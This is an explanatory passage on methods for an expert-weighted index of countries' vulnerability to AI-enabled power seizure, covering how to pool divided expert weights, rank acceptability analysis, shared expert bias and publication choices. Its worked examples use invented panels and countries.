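The most defensible approach is to use each kind of evidence only for the weights it can inform. Data on past coups can provide a rough starting point for the weights of the three political components. The builder would fit the regression, rule out negative weights, and give the result limited influence, because coups are only one route to power and the data come mostly from autocracies.

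Suppose the coup record divides the political weight between institutions, the army and elites as 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2, as in the invented regression, while the swing-weighting expert from earlier divides it as 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2. If the record counts for a quarter and the expert for three quarters, the shares become 0.275, 0.525 and 0.2. The choice of a quarter is a judgement, but it makes little difference for country A, whose average political score is 75.5 with the expert's division alone and 75 with the record's alone.

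The weight on the AI component has to come from experts. The builder can elicit it by swing weighting, check it against each expert's ratings of whole profiles, and use calibration questions to identify experts whose ranges are too narrow. The builder should then publish a range for the weight. Suppose the panel's pooled answers put the weight between 0.2 and 0.5. As the weight rises across that range, A's score falls from 63 to 45 and B's rises from 35 to 55. The two scores are equal at a weight of about 0.42, which is within the range, so the index should not rank either above the other.

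## How should disagreement among experts be represented?

A published range of 0.2 to 0.5 for AI's weight doesn't show whether the experts' answers are spread evenly across it or split half and half between the two ends. The invented panel below has five experts in two groups. The table gives each expert's budget, the scores it produces for three of the invented countries, and the rank it gives country B, the well-ordered state with a lot of AI.

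| Invented expert | Institutional | Civil-military | Elite | AI | A | C | B | Rank of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35 | 40 | 15 | 10 | 70.0 | 46.8 | 26.8 | 4 |
| 2 | 45 | 20 | 25 | 10 | 70.0 | 48.3 | 27.3 | 4 |
| 3 | 30 | 20 | 40 | 10 | 68.5 | 49.0 | 29.5 | 4 |
| 4 | 20 | 10 | 10 | 60 | 39.5 | 38.0 | 62.0 | 2 |
| 5 | 15 | 15 | 10 | 60 | 39.3 | 37.8 | 62.3 | 2 |
| Mean | 29 | 21 | 20 | 30 | 57.5 | 44.0 | 41.6 | 4 |

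The mean weights give AI 30 points and B a score of 41.6, but no expert on the panel gives AI that weight or believes that B has that score. The mean weights also put B about 2 points below C, while three of the experts put B about 20 points below C and the other two put it 24 points above.

Experts 1, 2 and 3 also disagree with one another. They give the army from 20 to 40 points and elites from 15 to 40, but their weights all produce the same ranking. The builder can leave that disagreement unresolved and concentrate on AI's weight.

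### Why experts disagree

Experts sometimes disagree only through carelessness. Morgan's 2014 slides, *Some Thoughts on Expert Elicitation*, describe bringing a junior colleague to each interview. The colleague has just reviewed the literature and points out when an answer conflicts with published work. Sometimes the expert had forgotten the work and changes the answer. More often the expert knows the work but distrusts it, for example because of how the other group calibrates its instruments, and the interviewer then learns the reason for a real disagreement.

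Experts may also read the question differently. Morgan reports an exercise in which senior science advisers to the US Environmental Protection Agency put numbers on words such as "likely". The lowest probability they would call "likely" varied by four orders of magnitude. The word "important" is hardly more precise. In *Policy relevant Results from an Expert Elicitation on the Human Health Risks*, a study of two flame retardants, the experts warned that misunderstood questions might have affected the results. They also wanted an "I don't know" box, because the form offered only "very low confidence". On the invented panel, expert 1 may have had a military coup in mind and expert 4 a takeover by the head of an AI company. Defining the event in the question could bring their budgets closer without changing either expert's views.

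Other experts understand the question in the same way but have different causal models. Experts 1 to 3 may think that any plotter will still need soldiers, while experts 4 and 5 think AI systems will do the soldiers' work. They may still agree about the weights. If all five would give AI 10 points while armies depend on people and 60 once they don't, they disagree only about timing, and the builder can publish one set of weights for each condition.

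Finally, experts can agree on every fact and still have different values. One might count a permanent dictatorship as ten times worse than a junta that falls within a year, while another might count it as only twice as bad. In the flame-retardant study, a few participants argued on ethical grounds for restricting the chemicals before there was full proof of harm, and more toxicology would not have settled that question.

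Averaging experts' weights works well when they disagree through carelessness, because random errors tend to cancel out. It works badly when experts have misread a question, which the builder should reword and ask again. If two groups hold different causal models, the average may describe a world that neither expects. If they differ in values, the average is at least a recognizable compromise, but choosing the panel is then a political decision.

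### One set of weights from five

The simplest pooling rule is the mean. If expert k gives component i a weight of wₖᵢ and there are m experts, the pooled weight is

w̄ᵢ = (1/m) × Σₖ wₖᵢ

In a weighted sum, averaging the experts' weights preserves any ranking of two countries on which all the experts agree, because a country's score under the mean weights equals the average of its scores under each expert's weights. All five experts rank A above C, for example, so A also ranks above C under the mean weights. But the mean doesn't show how much the experts disagreed, since a panel whose members all gave AI exactly 30 points could produce the same pooled weights.

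Some builders use the median instead. According to *Comparing Methods of Expert Elicitation for Treatment Effect or Borrowing Parameters* (2025), a review of methods for clinical trials, the median represents a "typical" expert and ignores extreme opinions, but how it accounts for uncertainty is unclear. The panel's medians are 30, 20, 15 and 10. They add up to 75, so the builder must rescale them, which gives AI 13 points and B a score of 29. AI's median would be 10 whether experts 4 and 5 had given it 15 points or 90. If two more experts like them joined, the median would rise to 60.

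The arithmetic mean is a poor way to combine the ratios that AHP produces. Experts 1 to 5 consider AI 0.29, 0.22, 0.33, 3 and 4 times as important as institutions. The mean of these ratios is 1.6, which makes AI seem more important. But the same opinions can be expressed as institutions being 3.5, 4.5, 3, 0.33 and 0.25 times as important as AI. The mean is then 2.3, which makes institutions seem more important. The geometric mean, which here is the fifth root of the product of the five ratios, avoids this contradiction. It gives 0.76 for AI relative to institutions and 1/0.76 for institutions relative to AI.

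Forman and Peniwati (1996), in *Aggregating Individual Judgments and Priorities with the Analytic Hierarchy Process*, distinguish two ways of using it. The builder can pool the judgements, taking the geometric mean of the experts' answers to each question and deriving weights from the resulting table. Or the builder can derive each expert's weights first and pool those:

wᵢ ∝ (w₁ᵢ × w₂ᵢ × … × wₘᵢ)^(1/m)

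Forman and Peniwati recommend pooling judgements when the members of a group give up their own preferences and act as one body, and pooling final weights when each member is an expert acting independently. A panel of coup and AI specialists fits the second case.

Pooling experts' judgements can produce a ranking that every expert disagrees with. In one example, three people compare two options on three equally important criteria. On the first criterion, two people favor option 2 by 2 to 1, but the third favors option 1 by 99 to 1, so the geometric mean favors option 1 by 2.9 to 1. The second criterion follows the same pattern with a different dissenter. On the third, everyone favors option 2 by 9 to 1. Option 1 wins on the pooled judgements, although each person's own totals favor option 2. The example depends on a ratio of 99, far above the usual maximum of 9 in the analytic hierarchy process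 (AHP).

A builder who uses AHP only to weight components can avoid this choice. *My part is bigger than yours* (2024) notes that the two procedures give identical results if the builder also derives each set of weights with geometric means. For the invented panel, both procedures give AI about 25 points and B a score of 37.6, which again does not match any panel member's view.

If weights are pooled geometrically, one expert who gives a component zero points removes it from the index, whatever the others think. Geometric pooling can also reverse a ranking of countries on which all the experts agree. Suppose one expert gives institutions 70 points, another gives AI 70, and each gives 10 to each of the other three components. Country X is 10 points more vulnerable than country Y on both institutions and AI, and 30 points less vulnerable on both the army and elites. Under either expert's weights,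 X scores 2 points higher than Y. The geometric weights are about 0.36 each for institutions and AI and 0.14 each for the army and elites, and under these Y scores about 1 point higher than X. The arithmetic mean is therefore the safer rule when experts divide a fixed number of points among components and the results are used in a weighted sum.

In a study of spare parts management for nuclear plants, Scala (2016) proposes using principal component analysis to give some judges more weight than others when a panel's judgements don't suit a plain geometric mean. This method needs care on a divided panel, because principal components give more weight to judgements that vary together, and judgements can vary together because the judges share a mistake.

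Whichever rule the builder chooses, a bigger panel makes the pooled weights look more certain. According to *Geometric mean-based pairwise comparison method with the reference values* (2026), adding experts can narrow the confidence intervals around the weights, under an assumption that holds when the experts have similar knowledge and work under similar conditions. The invented experts do not fit that description. If fifty experts split in the same proportions, with 30 giving AI 10 points and 20 giving it 60, the mean would be 30 with a 95 percent interval of about 23 to 37, which contains none of the experts' answers.

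### Asking the panel to agree

The Delphi method is meant to reduce disagreement before anyone calculates an average. Experts answer separately, see an anonymous summary of everyone's answers, and answer again. *Reconciliation of expert priors for quantities and events* (2023) describes a version in which each expert gives a range and three points of a probability distribution. The organizers circulate these values with the reasons behind them, usually for two or three rounds, and then average the final distributions with equal weights.

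Decent evidence supports the Delphi method. *Forecasting* (2020), a broad review of the field, cites work by Rowe and Wright showing that Delphi groups can forecast more accurately than unstructured ones. Anonymity also stops a famous general or laboratory head from dominating the discussion.

But experts can converge because they have learned something or because the procedure pushes them together. In *Modelling consensus building in Delphi practices for participated transport planning* (2015), which combines Delphi with AHP, the organizers ask panel members to move towards the range that contains the middle half of the answers. On the invented panel, that range for AI runs from 10 to 60, so nobody is asked to move. If expert 5 had also said 10, the range would shrink to a single point, and expert 4 would be asked to give up an answer that falls within the range when two experts give it.

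*The Human-AI Hybrid Delphi Model* (2025), which proposes a rival procedure, says that pursuing consensus can hide the conditions experts attach to their answers and sideline minority views. An expert's answer of "60 once AI can replace soldiers, 10 until then" could easily become an unconditional 30 by the third round. von Solms and Peniwati, in *To Agree or Not to Agree, That Is the Question*, also doubt that AHP groups should always aim for consensus.

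The Sheffield Elicitation Framework (SHELF) brings experts together in a meeting to agree on one distribution, but they don't always manage it. *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020) considers a group that narrows many distributions down to a few but cannot agree on one. The organizers then have to use those few separately or combine them mathematically. For this index, two well-argued positions on AI would be a useful outcome. A builder could plan for it by running Delphi for two rounds and circulating reasons as well as numbers, without asking anyone to move towards the middle. If the two groups still disagree after reading each other's reasons, carelessness or misreading is less likely to be the cause.

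### Ranges and distributions

A builder can also keep many sets of weights instead of one. In Multi-Criteria Mapping, one of the methods that da Silva Vieira and colleagues review, researchers interview each participant and report the lowest and highest weights for each criterion, both for the whole sample and for each group of stakeholders. A narrow range means that participants agree. On the invented panel, the weight on AI ranges from 10 to 60 overall, but everyone in one group gives it 10 and everyone in the other gives it 60, so only the group ranges show that the disagreement is between the groups. The interviews take a lot of work, and da Silva Vieira and colleagues consider them hard to repeat across countries and years.

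Separate ranges for each component also allow combinations of weights that nobody proposed, as Boresta and colleagues point out about the ranges they build from their language-model agents' weights. They want a clinic schedule that holds up under every combination in those ranges, so the extra ones only make it more cautious. The extra combinations are harder to justify in an index meant to describe expert opinion. For example, weights of 20, 20, 20 and 40 lie within the invented panel's range for every component, but they put B third, a rank that no expert gives it.

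A probability distribution can state which weights are more plausible. The usual choice for weights that sum to 1 is the Dirichlet distribution, whose density is

f(w) ∝ w₁^(α₁−1) × w₂^(α₂−1) × w₃^(α₃−1) × w₄^(α₄−1)

Let α₀ be the sum of the four αs. The average weight on component i is mᵢ = αᵢ/α₀. The weight's variance is mᵢ(1 − mᵢ)/(α₀ + 1), so a larger α₀ means more certainty about all the weights at once.

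This distribution fits the panel badly. With the panel's mean weights and an α₀ of 10, about half of the probability falls on AI weights between 0.2 and 0.4, a range none of the experts chose. Only 9 percent falls above 0.5, where two of the five experts put their weights. No other value of α₀ solves the problem. Matching the panel's spread on AI requires an α₀ of about 2.5, while matching its spread on institutions requires about 17. At 2.5, every α is below 1, and the density concentrates at the extremes, where some components get almost no weight.

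A mixture of two distributions works better:

f(w) = 0.6 × f₁(w) + 0.4 × f₂(w)

Here f₁ and f₂ are Dirichlet distributions, f₁ centered on the average budget of experts 1 to 3 and f₂ on that of experts 4 and 5. The mixture has a peak for each group and little probability between them. The shares 0.6 and 0.4 reflect only the number of experts in each group, so the builder should show how the results change with other shares.

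### Rank acceptability

Readers mostly want to know what the disagreement does to the ranking. Stochastic multicriteria acceptability analysis (SMAA), which Lahdelma, Hokkanen and Salminen introduced in 1998, answers this by testing many sets of weights. The original method looked for the weights that would put each option first, and *SMAA-2* extended it to every rank. *Robust sustainable development assessment with composite indices aggregating interacting dimensions* (2018) sets out the formulas. For country k and weights w,

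rank(k, w) = 1 + the number of countries that score higher than k under w

The rank acceptability of country k for rank s is the share of plausible weight sets that give it that rank:

bₖˢ = ∫ f(w) dw, taken over all w for which rank(k, w) = s

If the only plausible weights are the five experts' budgets, the integral becomes a count. Country D always ranks first and Country E last. For the other three countries, the next table compares that count with the result of treating every possible set of weights as equally likely. *Inducing a probability distribution in Stochastic Multicriteria Acceptability Analysis* (2023) describes this treatment as common when nobody has stated definite preferences.

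| Country | Weights used | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Five experts | 60% | 40% | 0% |
| A | All possible weights | 79.8% | 14.6% | 5.6% |
| B | Five experts | 40% | 0% | 60% |
| B | All possible weights | 20.2% | 11.3% | 68.5% |
| C | Five experts | 0% | 60% | 40% |
| C | All possible weights | 0% | 74.1% | 25.9% |

No expert ranks B third, and the zero in its row shows a split that the mean does not. It is just as easy to count how the experts rank each pair of countries. Three of the five rank A above B, and all five rank A above C.

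Like equal weighting, considering all possible weights gives results that depend on how the builder divides the index into components, even though it looks neutral. With four components, the average weight on each is 0.25, and AI gets more than 0.42, roughly the weight at which B passes A, in only about 20 percent of cases. If the builder splits institutions into two components, that share falls to 11 percent, though nobody has changed their mind about AI. The experts' own weights are a better basis when they are available.

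In *Stochastic Multiattribute Acceptability Analysis*, Greco, Ishizaka and colleagues argue that a single set of weights replaces everyone with an unrealistic "representative agent", whereas a distribution of weights can represent a population with different priorities. In their ranking of Italian regions, the southern regions did worst whatever the priorities, so people don't need to agree on weights to accept that result.

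Index builders can lose this benefit by condensing the shares again. *Robust measurement of innovation performances in Europe* (2019) reports each country's best, worst and most frequent ranks, which for B would be second, fourth and fourth. It also derives one expected ranking from the shares. The simplest way to do that is to average each country's ranks, which gives 2.4 for A, 3.2 for B and 3.4 for C. B would then be third, although every expert ranks it either second or fourth.

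### Whether to combine experts at all

The share of experts who give a component a particular rank is not the probability that the rank is correct. If a panel has three coup specialists and two AI specialists who disagree, the coup specialists' view is not 60 percent likely to be right just because they are the majority. Keith (1996) objected to pooling in *When is it appropriate to combine expert judgments?* because averaging equates the popularity of a view with its chance of being right.

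Morgan also generally prefers to show the range of judgements. He says a combined distribution may not represent anyone's view if the experts rely on very different models of how the world works. He adds that nobody should feed combined distributions into a non-linear model. A weighted sum is linear, so averaging the weights and averaging the scores both give B a score of 41.6. Ranking the scores is not linear, so the pooled results become misleading at that step.

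Morgan chooses experts to cover all the major perspectives in a field, without seeking a representative sample. This is a sensible way to find out what responsible people think, but it makes a headcount meaningless. If the organizers invited two AI specialists to include their perspective, the 40 percent reflects the invitation list.

If a sixth expert is added and gives the same budget as expert 4, AI's mean weight rises from 30 to 35, B's score rises to 45 and C's falls to 43. B then ranks third, and none of the six experts supports the resulting order. With three such experts added, five of the eight consider B more vulnerable than A, but A still scores 1.5 points higher under the mean weights because the other three see a much larger gap between the two countries. B moves ahead of A only when a fourth is added.

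A larger panel does not solve this. In *The use of expert elicitation in environmental health impact assessment*, practitioners recommend at least six experts and see less benefit from each one added after twelve. The invented panel is one short of that minimum, but twelve experts chosen in the same proportions would be just as divided. Giving each school of thought equal weight would stop a builder from changing the result by inviting more experts from one school. It would also put B third again, and the builder would have to decide what counts as a school, much as defenders of equal weights have to decide what counts as a component.

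People who want a pooled number also have good arguments. Governments often have to act before experts agree. Cooke's method, which weights experts by their accuracy, was a key aid to decisions during the long volcanic eruption on Montserrat, according to Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2019). A single index also makes it easier to track progress and compare countries, as da Silva Vieira and colleagues point out. The OECD publishes nine separate indicators for 362 regions so that readers can apply their own priorities, but Greco and colleagues think such a set may be harder to communicate than one figure.

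Averaging also has a mathematical justification. If the first group has a 60 percent chance of being right and the second 40 percent, the average, 41.6, is the estimate of B's score with the smallest expected squared error. It will be off by about 14 or 21 points, whereas the majority's score could be off by 34. Someone who has to divide a budget among countries in proportion to their vulnerability may prefer a certain but moderate error to the risk of a large one.

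That argument depends on probabilities that the panel hasn't supplied. The builder could ask each expert how likely the other group's causal model is to be right. If experts 1 to 3 said 30 percent and experts 4 and 5 said 50 percent, a pooled score would at least rest on stated beliefs. Without such answers, Keith and Morgan's argument is stronger for this index, because its main product is a ranking and pooling can produce a ranking that every expert rejects.

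*Four Common Simplifications of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis do not hold*, a study of river restoration, similarly suggests that large differences between experts may reveal schools of thought, and that analysts may do best to work out separately what each school implies. The clinical-trials review describes a cruder method, which splits a divided panel into optimists and pessimists by the numbers they gave. Grouping experts by their reasons is better, because two people can give AI 60 points for incompatible reasons.

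### When the whole panel is wrong

If the panel had agreed, its members could still all be wrong in the same direction. Suppose each expert's answer is the right weight plus an error b that the whole panel shares and an error of their own. With m experts whose own errors are independent and have a standard deviation of σ, the typical error of the mean is

√(b² + σ²/m)

If the experts' shared bias (b) and the spread of their individual errors (σ) are both 10 points, five experts have a typical error of 11.0 points and fifty have one of 10.1, because adding experts reduces only the error from individual spread. Shared bias affects even physicists. Morgan shows that for more than two decades the confidence intervals around the recommended values for the speed of light excluded the best current measurement.

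Political scientists are arguing about whether the same thing has happened to measures of democracy. The evidence for a worldwide decline comes largely from expert ratings. In *Measuring Democratic Backsliding* (2024), Little and Meng looked instead at indicators that need little judgement, such as how often ruling parties lose elections and whether leaders evade term limits, and found little sign of decline over the past decade. One exception was the number of journalists in jail, which has risen since about 2000.

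They suggest that experts have become stricter, or have simply heard more about abuses, as news coverage of democratic decline has grown. If everyone receives the same shock, then

change in average rating = real change + change in shared bias

V-Dem usually has five to ten experts rate each item, and their ratings typically differ by 20 to 25 percent of the scale. Its statistical model corrects for experts who are consistently harsh or lenient. But Little and Meng point out that the model assumes each expert's standards stay the same over time, so it can't correct for a shift in standards that all the experts share.

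The experts may still be right. Little and Meng accept that leaders may have switched to subtler methods that only an expert would notice, though they argue that such leaders should then be winning more elections. V-Dem researchers have disputed the choice of objective indicators and the claim of growing bias. The ratings alone can't settle the argument, because experts would agree just as closely whether they had all noticed a real decline or all read the same headlines.

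A panel on AI-enabled power seizure is more exposed to shared bias than V-Dem's experts are. The field is small, its members read the same few papers, and they have no election results to check their judgments against. Experts 4 and 5 may have reached 60 points independently, or both may have taken the figure from one persuasive report. The builder should ask each expert which evidence influenced them most, and count two experts who name the same report as less than two votes.

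If the survey is repeated every year, a frightening month of news could raise AI's weight and move B up the ranking. To check for this, the builder can include the same few invented countries each time. If experts rate an unchanged country as more vulnerable than last year, either their standards have shifted or they have learned that AI systems can do more. Their written reasons should help the builder tell which.

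### What to publish

V-Dem releases individual experts' ratings, which lets outsiders measure how much the experts disagree. An index of vulnerability should likewise be published with each expert's weights, the question that expert answered, and a short statement of the reasons for the weights. The invented panel's five budgets contain only twenty numbers, so publishing them would take little space.

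An expert who fears how a government or employer will react may give a more cautious answer if it will appear under their name. But readers need to know whether a panel member advises an AI supplier. The builder can list the members and their interests in one place and the numbered budgets in another, without linking them. Because the field is small, a label such as "military AI specialist" beside a budget could identify its author, so broad labels are safer.

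For the countries, the builder can replace the single column of ranks with a range and a score for each school of thought:

| Country | Range of ranks | Average score, experts 1–3 | Average score, experts 4–5 | Order reverses with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | 1 | 83 | 90 | – |
| A | 2–3 | 70 | 39 | B |
| B | 2–4 | 28 | 62 | A, C |
| C | 3–4 | 48 | 38 | B |
| E | 5 | 14 | 12 | – |

The last column matters because ranges can exaggerate the disagreement. All five experts put A above C, but the two ranges overlap, so a reader who saw only the ranges might think the experts disagree about which is more vulnerable. With 150 countries the column would be too long to print, and a searchable list of pairs would work better.

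Newspapers will still want a ranking. The index's builder can give them one that puts D first and E last, groups A, B and C together in places two to four, and explains that B's place depends on whether AI can replace the people a plotter now needs.
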